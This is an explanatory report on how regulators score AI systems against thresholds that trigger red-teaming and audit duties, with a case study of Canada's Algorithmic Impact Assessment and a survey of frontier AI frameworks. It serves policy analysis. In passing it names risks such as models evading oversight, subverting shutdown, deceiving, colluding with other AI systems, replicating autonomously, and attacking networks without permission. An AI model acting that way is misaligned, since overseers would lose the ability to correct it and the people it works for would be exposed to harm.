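# Scoring dangerous properties of AI systems, and the thresholds that make testing and audit mandatory

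## How a rubric and a threshold create a legal duty

Many laws regulate a hazard by measuring it. In the United States, children's products may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead in any part a child can reach, and a bank with $250 billion or more in assets faces stricter supervision by the Federal Reserve. Regulators have begun to treat artificial intelligence (AI) similarly. A regulator can score an AI system on the properties that make it dangerous. If the score is high, the regulator can require the developer to test the system, log what it does or open it to auditors, while developers of low-scoring systems have few duties or none.

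*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert review written for the state's policymakers, takes both of those examples from existing US law. It defines a threshold as "a simple decision rule" in which somebody compares a quantity with a set value, and whoever exceeds the value gets more scrutiny. The quantity is obvious for a bank, but usually not for an AI system. No instrument measures how dangerous a system is, so the regulator must first combine several observations into a quantity that can be compared with the threshold, using a written scheme called a rubric.

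### From property to duty

Suppose a regulator is worried about AI systems that break into computer networks. It picks two properties, which are features of a system that affect how much harm it could do. These are skill at intrusion and autonomy, or how much the system does without a person's approval. The regulator can't observe skill directly, so it needs an indicator, something observable that serves as evidence of the property. The indicator for skill is how many of 20 practice break-ins the system completes, and the indicator for autonomy is the set of permissions in the finished product. The rubric gives each property three levels, and each level has an anchor, a description of what a scorer must observe before assigning it.

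| Property | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at intrusion | Completes 0 to 3 of 20 practice break-ins | Completes 4 to 9 | Completes 10 or more |
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | A person approves only purchases and deletions | No person approves anything |

The rubric also has an aggregation rule, which adds the two scores to give one result. The legal duty begins when that result is above the threshold of 2. A developer whose system scores 3 or 4 must pay an outside team to spend two weeks before release red-teaming it, which means deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully.

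Suppose a company builds two products on the same model, which completes 12 of the break-ins. Its coding assistant waits for a click before every action, so it gets 2 for skill and 0 for autonomy. The total is 2, so the company doesn't have to red-team it. Its overnight agent works through a list of jobs with nobody watching. The agent scores 4, so it can't go on sale until the red team has tested it for two weeks. This duty follows from the score, even if nobody has shown that the agent harmed anyone. Every choice in the rubric therefore has legal force. If the regulator had used the higher of the two scores instead of their sum, and set the threshold at 1, the coding assistant would have needed red-teaming too.

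An early proposal for AI safety standards, from 2023, gave each standard two parts: a triggering condition, intended to track the properties of a particular system, and the obligations a developer takes on once it is met. For example, a developer whose system could copy itself and keep itself running without human help might have to spend at least 5 percent of the system's training cost on security audits over the course of a month before deploying it. The triggering condition could be based on a direct test of the capability or on a stand-in, such as training cost or the performance of a weaker predecessor. Some obligations required developers to take an action, while others required them to delay one, such as publishing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), until a round of red-teaming had found no problems.

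*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists three building blocks for regulation: safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are building, and some means of making developers comply. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes commitments under which, if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they are not.

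### How a score can be wrong

Scorers can disagree. Suppose a third product completes 9 practice break-ins when its developer tests it and 10 when an outside laboratory does, because the laboratory wrote better instructions. With a 1 for autonomy, the product scores 2 by the developer's count and 3 by the laboratory's, so one exercise determines whether a legal duty applies. Reliability is the degree to which repeated scoring of the same system gives the same score. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says a threshold should be specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model.

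Besides agreement among scorers, a test needs validity, the degree to which its score measures the danger it is meant to measure. Every scorer could agree that a system completes 12 practice break-ins, but practice break-ins might have little to do with what stops real attackers. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes how a test can mislead in both directions. A model that fails might have succeeded with different prompts, further training or better tools, so careful testers spend time on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. A model that passes might only be repeating solutions to similar tasks in its training data.

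A rule with a threshold can produce two kinds of error. A false negative is a dangerous system that escapes the duty. The coding assistant might be one, since a burglar can click "approve" at every step as easily as an honest programmer can. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a more likely case, in which a system trained on specialised data may be dangerous in one area and still do badly on general tests. A false positive is a harmless system that the duty catches, as the overnight agent would be if its only customer ran it on a sealed network. The developer then loses two weeks and pays a fee, whereas a false negative leaves the public exposed, possibly to something much worse. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and only a better rubric reduces both.

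### What the rubric scores

The coding assistant and the overnight agent shared a model but got different scores. A model is the trained program, and a system is what somebody builds on it, with its tools, permissions, filters and users. The European Union's AI Act regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains. Scoring the model takes less work, because one result serves every product built on it, but the result leaves out whatever the product adds. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports the objection that capability can come from how people use a model as well as from how a developer trained it. *Frontier AI Auditing* departs from a pure model rule and would make systems a central part of what auditors examine.

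A capability is something a system can do, such as deleting a company's backups. An agent that deletes them when somebody asks it to free up disk space has also shown a propensity, which is a tendency to act in a certain way. One success can establish a capability, but measuring a propensity takes many trials in situations that resemble real use, because testers need to know how often the behaviour occurs and in what circumstances. If the worry is a malicious user, capability matters most because the user supplies the intent. Propensity matters more when a system acts alone. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites the view that a capability threshold cannot by itself keep an AI system from going rogue, and lists behaviour as a separate dimension of safety. A filter does not remove a capability if a user with access to the weights can easily strip the filter out.

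A regulator deciding which AI systems need red-teaming has to score the systems themselves, but some rubrics score other things. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* draws on, scored 14 developers on how much they disclose. They averaged 47 percent for information about risks and 31 percent for mitigations. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy (SSP)* (2023) compared proposals for governing AI. Such scores are useful, but they don't measure how dangerous a system is, since a company can be open about a dangerous model or secretive about a harmless one.

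### Why the duties come in grades

Testing for dangerous capabilities can be very expensive. The Carnegie primer describes the ideal test of whether a model could stand in for an expert adviser on biological weapons. Researchers would recruit capable people with no relevant training, give some of them the model, and see whether they produce a weapon more often than a control group does. That experiment is too dangerous to run, and even a safe version with a harmless organism is expensive and slow. A regulator that required it for every AI system, including chatbots that book restaurant tables, would waste nearly all of the effort, because most systems could not give that kind of expert advice.

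*The California Report* argues that obligations should be proportionate to risk, so that organisations have the resources to comply and the rules do not stifle innovation. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, the United States and 29 other governments committed to consider such an approach. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that when regulators base the threshold on the computing power used in training, the burden falls only on the few companies able to carry out the largest training runs.

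A conditional duty is also easier to agree on. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon can support it because they think it will be triggered. The Carnegie primer argues that sceptics can support it too, since they expect developers to pay for little more than the tests.

There is a circularity here. If a developer owes expensive tests only when its system is dangerous, somebody has to suspect the system before testing it. The usual answer is to put cheap measurements in front of costly ones. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, separate three kinds of threshold by what they measure and what they are good for:

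- A compute threshold counts the calculations used to train a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers can forecast the number early, but it is a very rough guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter.
- A capability threshold concerns what the model can do. It tracks danger more closely, and they would make it the main trigger for safety measures.
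- A risk threshold limits the estimated probability and severity of harm. It might forbid a system from raising the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage by more than so many percentage points. In principle this is the right quantity. In practice the estimates are still too unreliable to decide cases, and Koessler and colleagues would mostly use risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds.

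Within capability testing, an early result can also make further tests unnecessary. According to the Carnegie primer, a model that answers biology questions worse than a person without AI help is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, and the developer may be able to stop there, depending on the details of the test. The 2023 proposal for safety standards addressed the circularity differently. A regulator could fine any developer that skipped the safety checks and whose deployed system later turned out to have the dangerous capability. This would give developers a reason to look for the capability, or to carry out the checks just in case.

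One drawback of grading is that a threshold draws a sharp boundary through risks that, as *The California Report* acknowledges, mostly vary continuously, so two nearly identical systems can have very different duties. Another is that somebody has to score even the systems that turn out to have no duties. Leaving the scoring to developers is risky. The report cites New York, where regulated companies decided for themselves whether an AI rule covered them, and very few concluded that it did.

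### Why write the rule down in advance

A regulator could avoid a threshold's sharp boundary by judging each system on its own facts. Traffic law involves the same choice, since it can set a limit of 70 miles an hour or require people to drive at a reasonable speed. The limit will catch some safe drivers on empty roads and miss some dangerous ones in fog. But drivers can tell in advance whether they are breaking it, and two drivers at the same speed get the same treatment.

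European judges have examined the choice between numerical and qualitative criteria in online platform regulation. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, about a tenth of its population. Amazon challenged the rule in the General Court of the European Union in *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), arguing among other things that lawmakers could have used "qualitative" criteria, as EU telecommunications law does. The European Commission had considered such criteria when it drafted the law, but rejected them because judging platforms case by case could create legal uncertainty and make designation slower and more expensive. Amazon did not dispute that the process would have taken longer and cost more, and the court accepted that this would have delayed the duties. On equal treatment, the court found that sorting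 platforms by number of users was neither arbitrary nor manifestly inappropriate, since larger platforms may expose more people to illegal content, according to its press summary, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23* (2025).

A published threshold also gives a court something definite to review. Zalando, an online fashion shop, had lost a similar case two months earlier, in a dispute partly about how many users it had. According to the court's summary, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-348/23* (2025), Zalando put its relevant users at about 30 million and the Commission put them at more than 83 million. Only people who had seen goods from outside sellers were supposed to count, but Zalando could not separate them from the rest, so the court let the Commission count everybody.

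It is less clear how far this helps a regulator with an AI rubric. In the Amazon case the court applied a lenient test, asking only whether lawmakers had made a manifest error. The ruling is also not final. *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations* (Tar, 2026) reported the company's appeal in February. Counting users also takes much less judgement than scoring a system's skill at intrusion. A rubric falls between the qualitative criteria that Amazon wanted and a plain head count. The regulator publishes the criteria beforehand, but somebody still has to apply the anchors to each system, and a developer who dislikes the result can dispute the score. If scorers often disagree, the rubric loses much of its promised predictability.

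### What exists in December 2026

Most binding rules for advanced AI use only part of this chain. The EU and several US states rely mostly on training compute. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, but the provider can rebut that presumption. *Beyond Training* surveyed the existing compute regimes and found none that imposes a duty based on the compute a model uses after training. Rubrics of dangerous capabilities appear mainly in proposals and in the frameworks that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind write for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares the features these frameworks share. Canada does have a full scored questionnaire with binding force. Its federal departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*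 before they put an automated decision system into production.

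## A rubric in use: Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

When somebody applies to the Canadian government for a work permit, a disability benefit or a job, software may sort the application before an official reads it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets the rules for such software. It took effect in April 2019, and every new system has had to comply since April 2020. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that a system is covered if it supports a decision that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests, even if an official makes the final decision. The department running the system must fill in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score puts the system in one of four levels, each with its own duties.

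### From 65 questions to a level

The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, which together give a raw impact score of up to 169. These are the maximum scores in the current edition, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat last updated in May 2026:

| Area | Questions | Maximum score | Example of what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Whether the system serves disadvantaged groups |
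| System | 9 | 17 | Who developed it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether its workings are hard to explain |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Whether it concerns, say, immigration or health |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | How long the effects last and whether they are reversible |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Whether the system uses personal information |
| Total | 65 | 169 | |

Another 41 questions cover mitigation, the precautions a department has taken or plans to take. They are worth up to 77 points, 10 for consulting people and 67 for measures such as audit trails and privacy safeguards. A department with at least 80 percent of the mitigation points (62 or more) may deduct 15 percent from its raw impact score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. Up to 25 percent is Level I (little or no impact), 26 to 50 percent is Level II (moderate), 51 to 75 percent is Level III (high) and anything above that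 is Level IV (very high).

Suppose a department plans a system with a raw score of 90, which is 53 percent of 169 and puts the system at Level III. If the department has 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, which is 45 percent and Level II. With 61 points, the system would get no deduction and stay at Level III. The same deduction moves any raw score between 87 and 99 from Level III to Level II, and any between 129 and 149 from Level IV to Level III. It never lowers a system by more than one level.

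### The duties at stake between Levels II and III

The Secretariat most recently amended the Directive on 24 June 2025. Under the 2023 text, a system that dropped from Level III to Level II had these duties:

| Duty | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | The system may decide without direct human involvement | A person must make the final decision, and people must intervene at specific points before it |
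| Approval to operate | None | The deputy head, the department's most senior official |
| Notice to the public | A plain-language notice wherever the department offers the service | The same, plus published documentation about the system |
| Staff training | Documentation on how the system works | Documentation and completed training courses |
| Continuity | None | Plans for recovery if the system becomes unavailable |
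| Peer review | At least one qualified expert | The same |

The most important difference in the example is that, with the 62nd mitigation point, an official no longer has to make the final decision. The peer review requirement does not change, because a second expert becomes compulsory only at Level IV. At both levels, the department must also give people an explanation when it refuses them a benefit or service.

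The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the 2025 amendments, kept the requirements for a human decision and the deputy head's approval at Level III. It proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve systems at the two lower levels, and dropped the row on continuity because other government policies already covered it. The current guidance still lists the extent of human involvement among the duties that increase with the level.

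Requiring a human decision may give only limited protection. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies warn in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* that officials may treat a system's output as objective, a tendency known as automation bias. An official who approves every recommendation satisfies the rule but provides little check on the system.

### How one department scored its system

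Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists every answer the department gave about a system for Employment Insurance, the federal benefit for people who lose their jobs. When new information about a claim arrives, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit. The department gets about 300,000 such cases a year, and got more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. It trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department could then close the cases with no predicted change and send the rest to its officers.

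The raw score was 30. Data contributed 18 points, impact 9, the project 2 and the type of decision 1. Seven of the nine impact points came from questions where the department chose the mildest option, because even "little to no impact" scores a point. The department had 29 mitigation points, too few for the deduction. The department appears to have used an earlier edition of the questionnaire, for which the Secretariat gave maximum scores of 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation. On that scale 30 is 24 percent, just below the top of Level I. Three more points would have raised the assessment to Level II, which requires a peer reviewer.

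The low score may well be right. The claims were terminated or dormant, staff checked random samples of the closed cases, and an officer would do the recalculation if a claimant asked about a file. But several answers are open to question. The department rated the effect on people's economic interests as little to none, while acknowledging that the model might classify someone entitled to a higher benefit as "no change". It reported that the model was 90 percent accurate at identifying unchanged claims. It said its clients were not particularly vulnerable, although they had all claimed unemployment benefits. It justified three of its impact answers, including those on rights and dignity, with the same paragraph about reducing officers' workload.

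Two of the answers also seem to contradict each other. The department reported that the system interfaces with other IT systems, which added 4 risk points, but later claimed a mitigation point because the information stays in a closed system with no connection to any other. At Level I, no outside expert had to review the assessment.

### Weak points in the scoring

A project can score more for its data than for its effects on people. A system whose decisions are permanent, irreversible and as harmful as the form allows would get all 52 impact points. If it also got the maximum for the type of decision and for the algorithm, its total would be 75, or 44 percent, which is still Level II. It would need at least another 11 or 12 points from the remaining areas to reach Level III, and more than 50 to reach Level IV. Yet the 2023 Directive described Level IV decisions as ones that often have irreversible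 and perpetual effects. In practice, such a system would probably use personal data and gain many of the missing points. Still, adding the scores allows mild answers in one area to offset severe ones in another, which a rule based on the highest area score would not.

The weights come from officials' judgement. Kaye, in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, interviewed two members of the Secretariat's team in 2024 for the World Privacy Forum, a research group. The team sets the points for each question according to its significance compared with the others, and the use of personal data adds points. The level is supposed to reflect the impact, but one argument for giving data a lot of weight is about ease of scoring, since a department can establish where its data comes from more easily than it can predict harm to somebody's dignity.

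Missing knowledge can also lower the score, because the Secretariat tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a precaution it can't confirm, but for risk questions it can understate the risk. The employment department got 4 points for using several data sources and 4 for the connections to other systems. If it had not known about either, its raw score could have been 22. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes "unsure" as a possible answer on whether the training data is biased and whether it represents the people served. Departments that choose it must explain why they are unsure.

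Departments earn mitigation points mostly for having a process, with little regard to how well it works. The employment department got 2 points for having a documented way to test its data for bias, whatever the tests found. A department with thorough paperwork could therefore reach 80 percent and lower its level even if its precautions did little. In defence of the deduction, precautions do reduce risk, and 80 percent is a demanding standard. The employment department scored only 63 percent. Oddly, though, a department that earns the deduction can be excused from having a human make the decision, even though human decision-making is itself one of the main precautions.

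Under the Secretariat's rules, carrying out the measures that the Directive requires does not change a system's level; only a new assessment can. But every department must complete a second assessment before the system goes into use, and some of its mitigation questions overlap with the required measures. A system could therefore be at Level III during design and Level II at launch.

Many of the answer options also lack concrete definitions. The 2025 wording on the duration of an effect distinguishes between months and years, which two people could apply in much the same way. But for effects on rights, health or economic interests, the options are only "little to no", "moderate", "high" and "very high", with a box for the reasons. The duties had a similar problem. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the Directive, told a parliamentary committee that departments had looked for the standard they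 would need to meet, but "that wasn't developed", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

### Who checks the answers

The department that wants to use a system also scores it. In the version that the employment department used, the answers stayed on the user's own computer, where the government could not see them, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. A team could in principle have tried different answers until the impact level fell.

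The Secretariat has departments fill in the form themselves partly so that they learn to understand and manage the risks of their own systems, and it recommends that people from several disciplines do it together. As safeguards, departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and repeat it before production to confirm that the results match the system they built. They must also publish the final version on a government website, be ready to produce documents that support their answers, and review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

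From Level II upwards, an outside reviewer checks the score. Under the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the reviewer first compares the answers with the available evidence to confirm the impact level. If the answers and evidence don't match, the review stops until the department has dealt with the discrepancy. The reviewer must state in the report whether the level is correct, and the Secretariat's *Complete the review checklist* has a question on whether any discrepancies point to a different level.

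The reviewer is not fully independent. The department chooses the expert and may pay the fee. The guide treats payment as a possible conflict of interest that the reviewer must disclose and the department must manage. It advises departments to choose someone from outside and to be wary of two departments reviewing each other's work. Reviewers don't have to reproduce the system's results. A department can publish a summary instead of the full report if it gives a reason, such as security.

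A larger gap is that the score peer review is supposed to check also determines whether peer review happens. A reviewer may notice if a department wrongly scores a Level III system as Level II, but a Level II system wrongly scored as Level I gets no reviewer. The main safeguard is then publication, which works only if an outsider reads the assessment closely enough to find the mistake.

### What the reviews found

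The Secretariat reviews the Directive periodically, and early on it found poor compliance. Bitar and colleagues, who worked on the policy at the Secretariat and were giving their team's view rather than the government's, counted only five published assessments since April 2019. They suggested that the number was low because the rule applied only to systems that departments had developed or bought since April 2020, because the pandemic had taken up staff time, and perhaps because some departments did not know about the Directive. The Secretariat had not disciplined anybody for breaking it.

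They also found that the Directive did not say when a department had to publish its assessment, so a department could wait until the system had been in use for some time. Departments also did not have to publish anything about their peer reviews. The Secretariat closed both gaps in April 2023, and since then departments have had to publish before a system goes into production.

Kaye reported that 22 assessments had been published by August 2024, nearly half of them for systems at the immigration department. Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials in charge, acknowledged that their quality was uneven but said it had improved over five years. IT departments had often completed the early ones, and in his view technical staff without a background in law or human rights might not be equipped for the job. His team helps departments that ask, but consulting it is optional. Deshaies also co-wrote the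 third review, so much of the available evidence on quality comes from the people who run the scheme. Kaye did not re-score any assessments, and how often departments arrive at the wrong level is still unclear.

Published assessments can be useful even if their scores are unreliable. William Tao, an immigration lawyer who has criticised the process, told Kaye that he was surprised when the immigration department released a supporting analysis for one of its systems. Lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the system sorted applicants.

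The first goal of the Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) was to "increase and verify" compliance. The Secretariat proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve each assessment before publication and confirm to the Secretariat, before the system went into production, that it met the Directive's requirements. The Secretariat would publish a summary of these confirmations every year. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the 2025 amendments strengthened the accountability of senior officials as well as testing and monitoring. The government has since published an early version of a register of its AI systems, partly compiled from the assessments. Outsiders could use such a register to look for systems that should have an assessment but don't.

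### Administrative decisions and catastrophic risks

The government built this tool for administrative decisions, such as who gets a benefit or a visa, not to assess catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The risks it covers are mainly unfair treatment, breaches of privacy and decisions that people can't understand or challenge. In the 2025 wording, the closest question to misuse is whether criminals might target the system, with fraud as the example. No question covers whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon or might act against its operators' instructions. In the edition that the employment department used, the question about a system's capabilities was worth no points.

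The duties would not fit those dangers either. They apply only to federal departments, and only once a system is in production, so the Directive places no duties on a company that trains a powerful model. AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a submission to the fourth review from an AI safety group, argued that the rules left critical gaps even for advanced systems inside government. The group wanted continuous monitoring and compulsory safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It based these proposals on nuclear power and aviation, where a mistake can do far more damage than wrongly closing a benefit claim.

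## Choosing the properties and defining their levels

Canada's questionnaire has almost nothing on cyberattacks or weapons, so a regulator worried about those dangers needs to score different properties. The usual way to find them is to start from a harm, trace the steps that lead to it, and ask which properties of an AI system would make one of those steps easier.

### Working backwards from a harm

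*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this exercise for cyberattacks. Developers typically begin with the worst outcomes, such as the destruction of critical infrastructure, and look for precedents like NotPetya, malware that spread through companies around the world in 2017. They also list the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and the people who might attempt one, from novices to highly organised groups.

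Suppose the harm is an attack that shuts down the computers of 200 hospitals in one night.

| Step | What normally limits attackers | Property that would make it easier |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the hospitals | Very little | None |
| Get into a network | Few people can find flaws that nobody has fixed | Skill at intrusion |
| Work through the network to the important machines | It takes days of skilled attention | Ability to carry out long tasks without help |
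| Do the same at 200 hospitals | Skilled people are scarce and expensive | Low running cost and the ability to run many copies |

A property belongs in the rubric only if it gives attackers something they lack. The ability to list hospitals doesn't qualify, because anyone can find a list. Different attackers lack different things, and a novice can't break into even one network. A hostile government may have people who can, but not enough of them to attack 200 hospitals, so it would gain more from running many copies of the system.

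The harm can also happen without an attacker. An agent that a hospital uses to test its own defences might also test neighbouring organisations' defences without permission. In that case the relevant property is a propensity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), about a model with strong cyber skills, covers both malicious people using the model and the model itself taking unauthorised actions.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, and sets each "critical capability level" at the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to do so. In the hospital example, a model that could break in but lost track of its task after an hour would not have the full set.

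Tracing paths to harm produces far more properties than anybody can test, so developers need a way to shorten the list. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability gets the closest tracking only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm and tests can measure it. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

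Two of these conditions exclude many dangers. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. NotPetya, one of the most destructive cyberattacks on record, did about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate, so a repeat would fall well short unless it also killed or gravely injured thousands of people. A regulator who cared about $10 billion attacks would have to choose properties that matter at a smaller scale. Requiring that a capability be measurable by tests is practical, but it favours dangers that people can already test for. OpenAI puts some of the other dangers, including help with nuclear weapons and the ability to undermine safeguards, in a separate group for further research.

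The method also covers only the paths that somebody has thought of. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, expect advanced AI to bring risks that nobody has anticipated. This is a reason to score some general properties, such as autonomy, as well as skills tied to a particular harm.

### What the main lists contain

Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act lists general properties that the European Commission uses when deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. They are the model's number of parameters (its weights), its training data, its training compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, its results on capability tests, and its reach among businesses and individual users. The item on capability tests includes autonomy and access to tools.

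Most of this information is easy to find, but it reveals little about danger. Annex XIII names no dangerous skill, although it gives biological sequences as an example of an input or output, and it doesn't cover propensities or how well safeguards work. Its criteria also overlap, because it lists parameters, training data and training compute separately. For a typical language model, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Since any two of these quantities can be used to estimate the third, a rubric that gave points for each would count size three times. The Commission avoids this problem only because it weighs the criteria together instead of adding them up.

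The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a much fuller list. Developers can sign the Code as a way to show that they comply with the Act. Its appendix on sources of systemic risk has three parts:

- Capabilities include cyber offence, help with weapons, manipulation, long-term planning, evading human oversight and automating AI research.
- Propensities include a tendency to deceive, discriminatory bias, disregard for the law, resistance to having goals changed, and collusion with other AI systems.
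- Other sources include the tools a model can reach, how its developer releases it, how easily somebody can remove its guardrails or steal it, and how many people use it.

The Code's list covers nearly all the dangers that people discuss, but it gives no levels or weights. Some items only seem to overlap. For example, a system can know how to use tools without having access to them, and it needs both to do damage. But self-improvement and the automation of AI research, which the Code lists separately, do overlap, because the same test result could raise a model's score on both. This is acceptable in a checklist for finding risks, but a regulator that turned the list into points would have to merge such items or decide which of them a given result counts towards.

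*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes a shorter scheme for agents, which grades them on autonomy, efficacy (how far they can affect their surroundings), goal complexity and generality. A regulator could use these grades to decide how much supervision an agent needs. However, the grades leave out what the agent is good at, so an agent that plans conferences and one that plans break-ins could get identical grades. Autonomy and goal complexity also tend to go together, because an agent needs some independence to finish a long and complicated job, so a single demonstration can raise both grades.

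The fourth list comes from a US bill that would ban some systems. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill they introduced in September 2026, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban extends to systems with certain "precursor" traits, as Reason magazine reported in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026).

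The summary leaves out nearly everything a tester would need, including whether "human" means an average person or an expert and how many tasks make a broad range. Sanders and Casar want a new federal agency to monitor dangerous capabilities and have them removed. They give two examples, subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. Both describe conduct as much as ability. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's network for an attacker can also find them for the hospital, and the difference is whether it has permission. The agency could try to train a model not to attack without permission, but removing the ability would also remove the model's use for defence.

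Definitions can prevent some double counting. Since 2025, OpenAI has split what it used to call "model autonomy" into self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication (surviving and spreading without help). It counts a threat under replication only if the model would not also be using capabilities from another tracked category, so a model that spread by hacking would be scored for hacking. The categories still overlap, because the top cyber level requires the model to work without human intervention, and long-range autonomy covers much the same ability.

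### Writing an anchor that somebody can check

Once a regulator has a property, it has to describe the levels. The easiest anchor to write is a phrase like "advanced cyber capability", which is as open to interpretation as "moderate" or "high" on Canada's form. Compare an anchor that names the task, the conditions, the success rate and a human comparison:

> The system receives a copy of a company network it has not seen before, standard security tools and a written goal. It reaches the target server in at least 5 of 10 attempts, with no human hints and a limit of 12 hours. Fewer than half of professional testers with five years' experience reach the server in the same time.

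Other people can now show when a scorer is wrong. The result does not count if the developer gave the system only two hours or left out the tools. The human comparison connects the score to the harm. Five successes in ten would mean little if any student could do as well, but if most professionals fail, the system may be supplying a skill that few people have.

The anchor's success rate must also be based on the path to harm. If an attacker can try 20 times without getting caught, a system that succeeds in one of every ten attempts gives them about an 88 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰), assuming the attempts are independent. The single-attempt rate is the right one when the first failure would expose the attack.

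Anchors that measure an improvement also need a fixed starting point. OpenAI measures how much a model helps with biological weapons relative to the tools available in 2021. For one of its weapons thresholds, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. Without a fixed date, each new model would be compared with the one before it, and a series of small improvements could make a weapon much easier to build without any single model reaching the level.

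Precise anchors go out of date quickly, though. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score gives only a lower bound on the model's ability. The company was also concerned that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. A law that named ExploitBench would have needed amending.

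Anthropic has moved away from precise anchors for similar reasons. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance because these could miss new risks or be too strict, and because its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. Anthropic now asks for a strong overall argument that a model is safe, and admits that people may disagree greatly about which arguments are strong enough.

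Anthropic's threshold for AI research was worded more loosely, which made it hard to interpret and apply. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. This could mean either that AI progress doubled or that researchers became twice as productive, and Anthropic (2026) had to explain in April that it meant the former. The company revised the threshold again in July, conceding that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Earlier in the year, Anthropic had acknowledged that concluding one of its models did not meet an older version of the threshold took more subjective judgement than it would like.

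A company can accept this because it interprets its own wording. But if a regulator's anchor carries a legal duty, developers will dispute the interpretation. As a compromise, the law could describe the task, the conditions and the human comparison in general terms, and the regulator could keep a list of current tests that it can update without new legislation.

### Tiers in the EU Code and the Oxford proposal

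Under the EU Code, companies write their own levels, with some conditions. For each systemic risk it identifies, a signatory defines risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and can add propensities or risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The company may use other criteria if tiers don't suit a risk, but not for the four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must also leave a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

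The rule about an unreached tier is useful because a scale can't register further increases in danger once a model has reached its top level. OpenAI's framework has no cyber level above Critical, and Astra reached Critical in September 2026. A company that relied on that scale alone would now have to add another level. The weakness of the Code's approach is that each company writes its own scale, so "tier 2" at one company may not match "tier 2" at another.

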